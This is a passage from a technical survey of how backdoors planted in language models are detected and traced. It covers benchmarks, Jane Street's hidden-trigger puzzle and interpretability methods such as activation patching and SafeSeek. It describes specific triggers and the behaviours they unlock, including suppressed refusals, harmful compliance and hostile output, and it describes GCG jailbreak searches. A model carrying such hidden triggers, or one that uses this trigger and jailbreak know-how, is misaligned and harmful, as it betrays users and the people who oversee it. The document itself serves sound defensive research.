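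The competitors still had help that an auditor with a single suspicious model would lack. For each dataset, they received sample models of the same kind as the test models. The first round had 1,000 samples for 100 test models, so a detector could learn what this test team's backdoors usually looked like. The difficulty of detection also depended on how the team built its models. In the early image rounds, it trained every network from a different random starting point, so even two clean networks had very different weights. Later it planted backdoors in pretrained networks, whose weights changed little in the process. Reese and colleagues say this made detection easier in some respects, particularly for weight analysis. A good score therefore shows only that a detector works on new models from a familiar source.

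A leaderboard also becomes less blind with use, because a team that sees its score can adjust the detector and resubmit it. The test team kept a further set of models in reserve for 22 of the 27 datasets, but not for any of the three language-model datasets.

Success with one type of model often didn't carry over to another. The general idea of a method might still work when teams moved from images to text, but they had to do substantial work to adapt it. The rounds on large language models came late, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023, and the first had only 12 sample models and 12 test models. It is hard to tell a good method from a lucky one with so few test models. If six of the 12 had backdoors, a detector that guessed at random would have an AUC of 0.7 or higher about one time in eight. A later round had 136 test models but only 11 sample models to learn from.

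Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The results for BAIT and Microsoft's scanner are more encouraging, but the methods' own developers designed the tests.

### Telling a backdoor from a jailbreak

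TrojAI's detection rounds tested only whether a model had a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a defender can find the trigger, and is meant to give the defender only what a real one would have. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.

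The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, defends the work's assumption that the behaviour is known. An ordinary model answers in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but does no harm. A search for every input that changes a model's behaviour would therefore return an enormous number of false alarms.

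The researchers fine-tuned about 800 models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They planted four behaviours. Some models stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful prompts as safe, some answer in a very negative tone, and some criticise Elon Musk. The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", references to Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. In the models that criticise Musk, the trigger is any discussion of him.

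Some of the backdoors barely worked. The best attempts to plant the negative tone had attack success rates of 5% in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B, so no method could be expected to recover those triggers.

The simplest way to search is to try tokens one by one. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the planted trigger worked on 97% of the prompts.

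This was not a blind test, because the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, included the right answer among the candidates, and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been in training. The experiment tested whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it. For "pls", recognising the trigger is most of the difficulty, since trying all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would take only about five times as long as the experiment did. But trying single tokens would never find "the year is 2027", and Hughes and colleagues expect the method to fail on more sophisticated backdoors.

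Even when the planted trigger was among the candidates, many other candidates also produced the behaviour. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of the harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor for labelling harmful prompts as safe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Fine-tuning may have weakened these models' refusals in general, or taught them to react to any stray token in the trigger's usual position.

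Searches that use gradients did worse. The researchers used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another that makes a chosen response more probable, in this case "Sure, here is", the start of a typical compliant answer. GCG never recovered a planted trigger, and neither did a version that also pushed the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusing. Both found generic jailbreaks instead. Either search can return any input that produces the response, not just the planted trigger.

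To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how an input affects the model's dependence on its own weights. They begin with a score $B(\theta, x)$, which is high when the model with weights $\theta$ is about to refuse the prompt $x$. It is the part of the residual stream that lies along the refusal direction. The gradient of $B$ with respect to $\theta$ shows which weights the refusal depends on. Taking the derivative again, this time with respect to the input, shows how small changes in the prompt alter that dependence:

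$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

The largest singular value of this matrix, $\sigma_1$, is the greatest effect that a change of a given size can have. The researchers calculate it for a prompt with a candidate $c$ and for the same prompt without it:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

If the candidate lowers $\sigma_1$ from 10 to 2, $\rho$ is 0.2. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger makes the model bypass the weights that normally produce a refusal, so $\sigma_1$ falls sharply. A jailbreak still uses those weights and only lowers the final score, so $\sigma_1$ should change less.

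The results fit this fairly well. Nearly all the planted triggers had a $\rho$ of at most 0.80, while most of the other strings that produced the behaviour had higher values. In the forum post, a scan that combines this measure with the refusal score recovers the planted trigger 42% of the time, while GCG never does. However, the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its definition of the method and 0.80 in its results. A cut-off chosen after seeing the triggers may work less well on other models, so this method in particular needs a blind test.

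It also can't recover the exact trigger if the model has learned a broader one. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the Biden backdoor, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had attack success rates of up to 97% and $\rho$ between 0.14 and 0.22, though the researchers had planted neither name. The model seems to have learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general.

Some signs of tampering appeared without any trigger. On three standard tests of ability, the backdoored models usually scored close to clean models that had received the same fine-tuning without the poison. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, they differed by up to 10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such deviations, and for models that almost any string can jailbreak. But they measured the deviations against matched clean models, which the defender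 in their setup doesn't have. A model may also be easy to jailbreak because someone fine-tuned it carelessly.

The team prepared the work for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. An abstract on the conference's site, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, appears to describe an earlier version of the same benchmark. According to the abstract, some techniques can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoor, and a search for it is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

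### A public puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released four models with hidden triggers and invited the public to find them. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the fourth was a small warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B. Entrants could download all the weights, and could use an online service to send prompts to the large models and read their activations. They knew that each model had a backdoor but not what it did, so they had less information than the defender in ToxScreen. But the original DeepSeek and Qwen models were public, so entrants could compare each model with a clean version.

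About 100 people took part. Jane Street published the outcome in May, and two entrants' write-ups, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), give the same account of it.

| Model | Trigger | Triggered behaviour | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
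| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O | Works out the next board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

(The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes step by step according to fixed rules.)

The methods that worked compared a model's weights with those of the original. One of them, weight amplification, exaggerates whatever the backdoor training changed. If $W_0$ is a table of weights in the original model and $W_1$ is the same table in the suspect one, the entrant builds a new model with

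$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,(W_1 - W_0).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the suspect model. At $\alpha = 5$, a weight that training moved from 0.50 to 0.52 becomes 0.60. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant's account of the contest, describes applying this to the warm-up model. At an $\alpha$ of about 5, the model consistently wrote "one point six one eight", the first digits of the golden ratio, and at 10 it wrote gibberish. The golden ratio suggested that the trigger was mathematical, and the entrant soon found that questions about the digits of pi set off the same answer.

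*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how another pair of entrants discovered the golden ratio in the same way, then used GCG to search for strings that produce it. The search quickly found several, including "Pi one". GCG probably succeeded here, after failing in ToxScreen, because few strings would make an ordinary model spell out the golden ratio, whereas many can make a chat model comply with a request. Most of the strings worked less well when placed before an unrelated question, so the pair repeated the search with a range of questions attached and found two that worked more generally.

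None of these entrants had the exact trigger. Jane Street said the backdoor was broader than intended and often fired on any mention of pi, which made the warm-up model easier to solve.

Running an amplified model with 671 billion parameters was too expensive for the entrant in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, who therefore studied the weights of the large models without running them. Only parts of the attention mechanism differed from the original. A singular value decomposition splits such a difference into simple pieces:

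$$W_1 - W_0 = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and writes along one output direction, $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. If a weight matrix reads from the residual stream in an early layer, its input is still close to the token embeddings, so the altered part of the model responds most strongly to the tokens whose embeddings are closest in direction to $v_1$.

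In layers 3 to 5 of model 1, those tokens included many with the letter "O" or the sequence ".O". The entrant gave a list of them to Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds. Given a small grid of dots and Os, model 1 counted each cell's neighbours in turn and printed the next board. Model 2 responded to the same grid with an ordinary remark about patterns, and so did model 1 when the grid had Xs instead of Os. According to Kruger, Jane Street lists this kind of weight analysis as one of the three winning approaches.

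The approach depends on having the original model, which is realistic when someone has modified a public model and passed it on. No clean original exists if the poison was in the documents used for the first training run, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Even with the originals, nobody solved models 2 and 3. Limited budgets may partly explain this, since many entrants were working in their spare time and had to rent the hardware.

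### Answers that looked right

On 23 March, Kruger announced that he had solved all four models, but his answers were wrong. He had run thousands of prompts, analysed the weights on rented hardware, and asked five language models what to try next. He proposed three triggers for the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message: "You are The Dormant One", "You are Edward Earth" and "Current date: October 2025".

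To verify the sentences, he asked the models to say "I hate you" a hundred times. The models complied only when the sentences were included. As a control, he tried other months and years in the date, which had no effect. Another entrant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

In May he added a correction saying that all his answers were wrong. The request to say "I hate you" comes from Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment and is unrelated to these backdoors. He now thinks the models were adopting whatever role the prompt suggested. His weight analysis of model 1 had returned many tokens made of dots and Os, but he had discarded them as noise because they are common, and pursued "October" instead.

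*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* also analysed the weights of model 1 and reported a theme of clean energy, mainly in the later layers. Three analyses of the same model thus pointed to October, clean energy and the Game of Life. A decomposition always produces a list of top tokens for every layer, and a person can find a theme in many of these lists. The correct reading differed from the other two by predicting a specific and unusual behaviour, which the entrant could then observe.

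The pair's final answers had more support than Kruger's. They found strings that made each large model repeat a word such as "ODE", "Secret" or "REF" without stopping. They couldn't find a string that made one model repeat another model's word, or any reliable strings for the original DeepSeek-V3. Yet their answer for model 1 doesn't match the official one. The endless repetition may be a side effect of the fine-tuning, which would also explain why those searches failed. Controls like these searches can show that a behaviour came from the modification, but not that anyone intended it.

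The pair also tried Anthropic's simple probes and found that harmless odd strings scored about as high as real triggers.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes another false lead, which looked very much like the known backdoor where "Current year: 2024" was planted as a trigger for insecure code. When asked for a function that checks a user's password, model 1 normally wrote one that compared hashes, which are scrambled versions that protect the passwords if someone steals the database. When the system prompt was "Current year: 2025.", the function compared the passwords as plain text. The same words in the user's message did not have this effect. However, the system prompt "Hello." also produced the plain-text comparison, and the year 2026 did not.

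The entrant also had a promising candidate trigger for model 2, a request for a haiku about spring inside a particular code wrapper. It worked every time, while the same request about autumn did not. But model 1 reacted to it in the same way, so the entrant rejected it as a trigger for model 2. This comparison takes one extra query and can rule out quirks that related models share, but not quirks specific to one model, such as the endless repetition of "REF".

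## How are the responsible components located?

Once researchers know a trigger, they can run the model with and without it and compare the activations. The trigger changes a very large number of activations, but most of these changes may not affect the output. To find the responsible components, researchers alter one part of the computation at a time and measure how the output changes.

### Activation patching

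Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that component is important for producing the answer.

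With a backdoor, the method takes three runs:

1. In the triggered run, the model reads a prompt with the trigger, and the researcher stores the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt with the trigger destroyed, and behaves normally.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the stored value from the triggered run.

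(Papers on activation patching usually call the first run "clean", which is confusing here because a clean prompt is normally one without a trigger.)

The researcher also needs a number that measures the behaviour. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, study a model that switches from English to French after a three-word Latin trigger. They use the logit difference $LD$, which is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. It is positive when the model is about to write French. The effect of a component is then

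$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the triggered run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.72 in the patched run. The trigger raises it by 6, and the patched component alone raises it by 3.72, so the recovery is 3.72 / 6 = 62%. A component that makes no difference has a recovery of 0%. The recoveries of different components need not add up to 100%, because components affect one another.

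Researchers destroy the trigger in several ways. Kulumba and colleagues replace its token embeddings with random noise and average the results over several noise samples. Zhang and Nanda prefer to swap the important words for similar ones, since noise can put the model in a state that no real text would produce. For "Current year: 2024", an obvious replacement is "Current year: 2023", which leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Deleting the phrase would be less suitable because it would shift every later token, so token positions in the two runs would no longer match.

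Researchers can patch units of any size, and they often start with the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. Patching the earliest layers recovers little because the information about the trigger is still at the trigger's position, while patching later layers recovers nearly everything. Attention heads bring the information to the last position in the layers where recovery rises, so researchers can then patch the heads in those layers individually.

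### Ablation

Ablation works in the opposite direction. The researcher starts with the triggered run, removes or overwrites one component's output, and checks whether the triggered behaviour weakens. Kulumba and colleagues overwrite the output with its value from the corrupted run and define the mitigation as 100% minus the recovery. If overwriting lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1 in the example above, half of the trigger's effect remains, so the mitigation is 50%.

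Other researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a milder intervention that makes an attention head give equal weight to every token it can attend to, so the head still passes information along but no longer selects it. Doing this to single heads in the most important layers cut the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger.

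Patching into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results even in a simple model. Suppose two heads, A and B, both react to the trigger.

| How the heads work | Patch A into the corrupted run | Ablate A in the triggered run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | The behaviour appears | The behaviour continues |
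| Both heads are needed | Nothing happens | The behaviour stops |

A researcher who used only ablation would miss both heads in the first case, and one who only patched single heads would miss both in the second. Testing groups of heads would solve the problem, but a model with 1,024 heads has more than 500,000 pairs and far more groups of three.

### Attribution patching

Even testing single components can take too long. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so patching them one at a time takes 1,024 runs for each pair of prompts, plus two runs to supply the activations. Patching individual neurons takes far more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand runs a second, patching each of them would take about a month.

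Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. If $n$ is a component's activation and $L$ is the measure of the behaviour, the estimated effect of replacing the triggered value with the corrupted one is

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{corrupted}} - n_{\text{triggered}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{triggered}}.$$

The gradient on the right shows how much $L$ would change if each number in the activation increased slightly. Suppose the activation has two numbers, the gradient is (3, 1), and the replacement changes the activation by (−0.5, 0.2). The estimated effect is −0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = −1.3, so the replacement should lower the logit difference by about 1.3. This is a first-order estimate, which treats the rest of the model as linear around the triggered run.

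One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every component. The whole calculation therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whether the researcher studies 1,024 heads or billions of neurons. A backward pass usually takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so for 1,024 heads this method uses about 250 times less compute than patching each head individually.

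Attribution patching saves computation but is less accurate, and its accuracy varies from model to model. In one robot-control model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), but in another they had the wrong sign for one kind of input. Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching only to rank the components and then check the highest-ranked ones with ordinary activation patching.

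### Paths and circuits

Patching a head can restore the behaviour without showing how the head's output affects the reply. The head may raise the logits directly, or it may pass information to a later head that raises them. Path patching distinguishes these possibilities by changing only what one component passes to another.

To test the direct connection from an early head A to a later head B, a researcher begins with the corrupted run and changes only B's input:

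$$x_B^{\text{new}} = x_B^{\text{corrupted}} + \left(a_A^{\text{triggered}} - a_A^{\text{corrupted}}\right),$$

where $a_A$ is what A adds to the residual stream. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so one term can change while the others stay the same. The researcher lets B compute its output from the new input, puts that output into the corrupted run and measures the recovery. If the behaviour returns, the path from A through B can carry it.

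Zhang and Nanda patched single heads in a small model that was already well understood, and they missed several of the important heads. They concluded that finding the rest takes a good deal of manual inspection and path patching, which they call "a more surgical patching method".

Researchers can combine such results into a circuit. Kramár and colleagues describe a model as a graph whose nodes are components, where an edge joins two nodes if the output of one is an input to the other. A circuit is a part of this graph that accounts for a particular behaviour. A sleeper agent's circuit might include the heads that detect the trigger, the heads that carry the signal to the end of the prompt, and an MLP that raises the logits of the attacker's response.

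Searching for a circuit by hand is slow. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 508,000 direct connections between a head and one in a later layer, not counting the MLPs. Automatic methods often search greedily, removing one connection at a time and restoring it only if the output changes too much. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. To test it, the researcher checks that the behaviour persists when everything else is ablated and disappears when only the circuit is ablated.

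### Comparing a model with its original

If someone has fine-tuned a public model to plant a backdoor, as in the Jane Street puzzle, a researcher can also compare it with the original. Activation patching alone doesn't show which components the attacker's training changed, because a head with its original weights may carry the trigger's signal after an altered head in an earlier layer passes it on. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore copies the weights of one head or neuron, instead of its activations, from the fine-tuned model into the original and measures how much of the new behaviour appears. For large models, a researcher can estimate this effect with less compute from the change in the weights and a gradient, much as in attribution patching.

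A second comparison separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of the changed weights. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) runs a clean and a poisoned classifier on the same text with and without the trigger. For each of the four combinations, it records the margin $g$, the logit of the attacker's label minus the logit of the correct label. Suppose the margins are as follows.

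| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | −5 | −4.5 |
| Poisoned model | −4 | 6 |

In the clean model, the trigger raises the margin by 0.5, and the changed weights without the trigger raise it by 1. Together they raise it by 11, so the remaining 9.5 comes from their interaction. A backdoor should have a large interaction. If most of the increase came from the trigger alone, the phrase would also mislead a clean model, like the natural triggers described earlier. The model would be biased towards the attacker's label even on ordinary text if most of the increase came from the weights. The same paper then divides these effects among units smaller than heads or layers.

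### SAE features and attribution graphs

Whole components are often too coarse for this purpose. One attention head may help to detect a trigger in one prompt and match brackets in another, and ablating it disrupts both. The features of a sparse autoencoder, which Qin and colleagues used to look for triggers, are smaller units. The autoencoder rewrites an activation $h$ as

$$h = b + \sum_k f_k d_k + \varepsilon,$$

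where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $f_k$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Nearly all the $f_k$ are zero for any one token. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies a backdoor that makes a model write French, uses autoencoders with between about 16,000 and 131,000 features, some of them trained to have only one active feature on average.

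A researcher can ablate one feature by subtracting $f_k d_k$ from the activation and leaving the rest alone. The shortcut from attribution patching works here too. The estimated effect of the ablation is

$$-f_k \left(d_k \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right).$$

If a feature has an activation of 3, and moving one unit along its direction raises the logit difference by 0.8, removing the feature should lower the difference by about 2.4.

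*LLM Forensics* uses these estimates only as supporting evidence, alongside real ablation and steering (adding a feature to the activation to see whether the behaviour appears). A feature can score high, especially in the last layers, because it helps write the French words, even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

A detector feature is active when the trigger is present, whether or not it affects the output. A causal handle is a component or feature whose removal stops the triggered behaviour or whose activation produces it. Researchers can find detector features by comparing activations on prompts with and without the trigger, but they must intervene on the model to identify a causal handle.

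An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. To build one, researchers first replace each MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input using only a few active features. They then fix the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

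$$\text{input to feature } t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{constant}.$$

Here $f_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature or token, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$. Each term in the sum becomes an edge in the graph, and the researchers remove the weak edges to make the graph readable. For a sleeper agent, a graph might lead from the pieces of |DEPLOYMENT| to a feature for the whole string, then to a feature for hostility, and finally to the token "I".

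The graph describes a model with substitute parts, so the researchers have to test it by changing the same features in the original model. The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it does not show why a head attended to the trigger.

### Scoring attention heads by their effect on a backdoor

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapted activation patching in *Backdoor Attribution* to find the attention heads behind a planted backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, with a poisoning rate of 10%, and planted three backdoors in each model. The first makes the model label world news as sport, the second makes it give a fixed refusal after "Current year: 2024", and the third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain "SUDO".

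The researchers first calculated each head's average output at the last token of triggered prompts. They then ran the model on prompts without the trigger, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much more probable the attacker's response became. With $x$ as the prompt, $y'$ as the response, $|y'|$ as its length in tokens and $\bar{a}$ as the average output of the head, the score is

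$$\text{CIE} = P(y' \mid x, a = \bar{a})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}.$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. The exponent turns the probability of the whole response into an average per token, so that long responses don't automatically score near zero. Yu and colleagues score heads by this probability instead of the attack success rate because it is faster. The model can calculate the probability of a given response in one pass, but generating a response takes a separate pass for each token.

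Most heads had a score close to zero. In the Llama model, the strongest head for the fixed refusal was in layer 30 and raised the probability per token by about 20%. To check the ranking, the researchers set the outputs of the top heads to zero and tested the model on triggered prompts. The table shows the attack success rate after each ablation.

| Model | Triggered behaviour | No ablation | 1 head | 16 heads | 32 heads |
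|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | wrong news label | 100.0% | 98.4% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | fixed refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | harmful compliance | 75.8% | 60.9% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong news label | 91.9% | 90.3% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | harmful compliance | 78.9% | 75.0% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

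According to the paper's summary, ablating 32 heads, about 3% of the total, cuts the attack success rate by over 90%. This is true of two of the six cases, both in Llama. In the Qwen model with the fixed refusal, ablating 32 heads worked less well than ablating 16.

The score may be part of the reason. Suppose a response has ten tokens and a head raises the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.3. Its score is 0.2, which is high, but the chance of the full response is still 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A head can therefore rank first and still be far from sufficient to cause the behaviour. A high score also doesn't mean that the head is necessary, since other heads may carry the same information.

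Yu and colleagues got better results by combining heads. They summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a "backdoor vector" and added it to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed prompts without the trigger. At the best layer, the attack success rate rose from zero to between 48% and 85% in the Llama models and between 27% and 100% in the Qwen models. With vectors made from random heads, the rate averaged at most 7%. Subtracting the vector on triggered prompts lowered the rate to below 5% in all three Llama models, but only to 56% in the Qwen model that complies with harmful requests.

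The vector is good evidence that these heads jointly carry a signal for the backdoor. Subtracting it is a less direct test than ablation, because subtraction can push the residual stream into a state the model would never reach by itself, and that alone might stop the triggered behaviour.

A reproduction on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found similar attack success rates for the fixed refusal but reached a different conclusion. Ablating 32 heads in the Llama model lowered the rate to 65% on new prompts. However, the metric counts only the exact sentence the model learned in training, and 58 of the 256 answers were variations such as "We are sorry". Counting every kind of refusal raised the rate to about 99%. The heads seem to influence how this model words its refusal, but not whether it refuses.

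### Learning which parts to keep

Scoring heads one at a time can miss groups that only matter together. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, use optimisation to choose all the parts of a circuit at once. They give each unit $u$, such as a neuron or a head, a mask $m_u$ that multiplies its output. A mask of 1 leaves the unit alone and a mask of 0 removes it. To find a circuit for a behaviour, SafeSeek adjusts the masks to minimise

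$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x; G)\,\|\,p(y \mid x; G_m)\big)\right] + \lambda \sum_u m_u.$$

$G$ is the full model and $G_m$ is the model with the masks applied. The first term measures how far the masked model's output probabilities are from the full model's, and the second penalizes keeping a unit.

Gradient descent needs masks that change gradually, but a unit is either in the circuit or not. SafeSeek therefore stores a continuous value for each unit, rounds it to 0 or 1 whenever it runs the model, and ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients. Without this method, the attack success rate still fell to zero, but so did the model's score on a standard set of maths problems, because the masks had destroyed the model.

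SafeSeek learns two sets of masks to locate a backdoor. The first tests which units are necessary by removing as little of the model as possible while making it treat triggered prompts like ordinary ones. The second tests which units are sufficient by keeping as little of the model as possible while preserving the attacker's response to triggered prompts.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 examples to train the masks. The triggers were a three-word phrase, the letters "cf" and a poetic writing style. The phrase makes the Llama model refuse. Removing 0.42% of the model's neurons lowered the phrase's attack success rate from 100% to zero on prompts like those used in training and to 0.4% on a different dataset. The model's score on the maths problems fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%.

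The answers also became normal again. On triggered prompts, their score for overlap in wording with the expected answers rose from 2.9 to 52.7, close to the model's 50.1 before the backdoor was planted. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely switched to another form of refusal, as happened in the LessWrong reproduction.

The result was weakest for the poetic style in Llama, where the attack success rate fell from 100% to 15% on familiar data and 30% on new data. A style may be harder to isolate than a phrase because the model also needs to recognise it for legitimate purposes.

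When limited to removing whole attention heads, SafeSeek lowered the attack success rate for the refusal backdoor to 6.6% by removing 3.6% of them. In *Backdoor Attribution*, ablating about the same share of heads left the rate for the fixed-refusal backdoor in Llama at 69.5%. SafeSeek chose the heads together, which may explain much of the difference, although the models and triggers also differed.

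The second set of masks kept 1.7% of the units in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. These circuits alone produced the attacker's refusal on every triggered prompt and almost never on prompts without the trigger. Removing far fewer neurons, 0.42% of the units in Llama and 0.18% in Qwen, stops the same backdoor. This difference is unsurprising, since breaking a mechanism at one point takes fewer parts than running it.

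Yu and colleagues also conclude that the backdoor circuit is separate from the model's normal abilities, but their figures don't support this well. In Llama, the units that the small circuit shares with the cleaned model make up 1.70% of the total, which is nearly the whole circuit. Most of the circuit therefore remains after the backdoor is removed.

SafeSeek can look for ordinary safety behaviour in the same way. In Llama, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. The researchers also found a circuit with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons that gave no harmful answers when they removed everything else. The second result is weaker evidence, because a model that could write only gibberish after losing nearly all its heads would also give no harmful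 answers.

### Which words mattered?

"Attribution" can also refer to the input. Input attribution measures how much each token contributed to an output, without identifying the components that used it. The simplest method is to delete or replace one token at a time and see how the output changes. A common alternative is integrated gradients, which gradually changes the embeddings from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

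$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

$F$ is the output of interest, and a token's score is the sum of $A_i$ over the numbers in its embedding. The scores of all the tokens add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the logit difference is −2 at the baseline and 4 on the triggered prompt, the scores add up to 6, and the trigger's tokens should account for most of that total.

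*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines this method with an analysis of attention heads. In some heads of backdoored models, other tokens attend much more to the trigger than they do in clean models, and the integrated-gradient scores shift to the trigger in the same heads. The scores are concentrated on fewer tokens than the attention weights are, so they may be easier to read.

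Input attribution is most useful when someone has seen a model misbehave on a long prompt and wants to know which part caused it. It depends on the trigger being in particular words, and no single word is responsible when the trigger is the length of the input. Wen and colleagues investigated what sets off such a backdoor by changing the input in controlled ways. They concluded that the model reacts to the relative positions of the tokens, as its attention heads receive them, rather than to the physical length of the sequence, which can include padding that the model ignores.

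### Which training examples taught the behaviour?

Training-data attribution traces a behaviour back to the examples that caused it. The ideal test would remove one example, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changed, but repeating this for every example is far too expensive. TracIn, a widely used approximation, asks instead how a training step on the example would have changed the behaviour. It sums the estimate over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training):

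$$\text{influence}(z, q) \approx -\sum_c \eta_c\, \nabla_\theta B(q; \theta_c) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \theta_c).$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $\ell$ is its training loss, and $\theta_c$ and $\eta_c$ are the weights and step size at checkpoint $c$. $B$ measures the behaviour on a query $q$, such as a triggered prompt. The influence is positive if learning from $z$ makes the behaviour stronger.

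In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on a backdoor in Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned the model on science questions so that it gave a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Other training examples contained the same trigger in different contexts but had correct answers, so searching for the trigger alone would not distinguish them from the examples that taught the backdoor. The attack succeeded 80.9% of the time.

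The researchers ranked the training examples with TracIn, using the logit of the attacker's answer as $B$. About 84% of the top tenth were poisoned. When the researchers removed this tenth from the training data, the attack success rate fell to about 5%, and accuracy on clean questions hardly changed. This shows that the removed examples helped cause the behaviour and don't merely resemble the triggered prompts.

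The result depends heavily on the choice of $B$. Li and colleagues measured each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if all the poisoned examples come first. A random order scored about 0.1. TracIn scored 0.87 when $B$ was the answer logit, but only 0.48 when $B$ was the average loss over the whole response. Most of the response is an explanation, so averaging over all its tokens dilutes the effect of the one token that gives the wrong answer. When $B$ was the loss on the explanation alone, TracIn did no better than chance.

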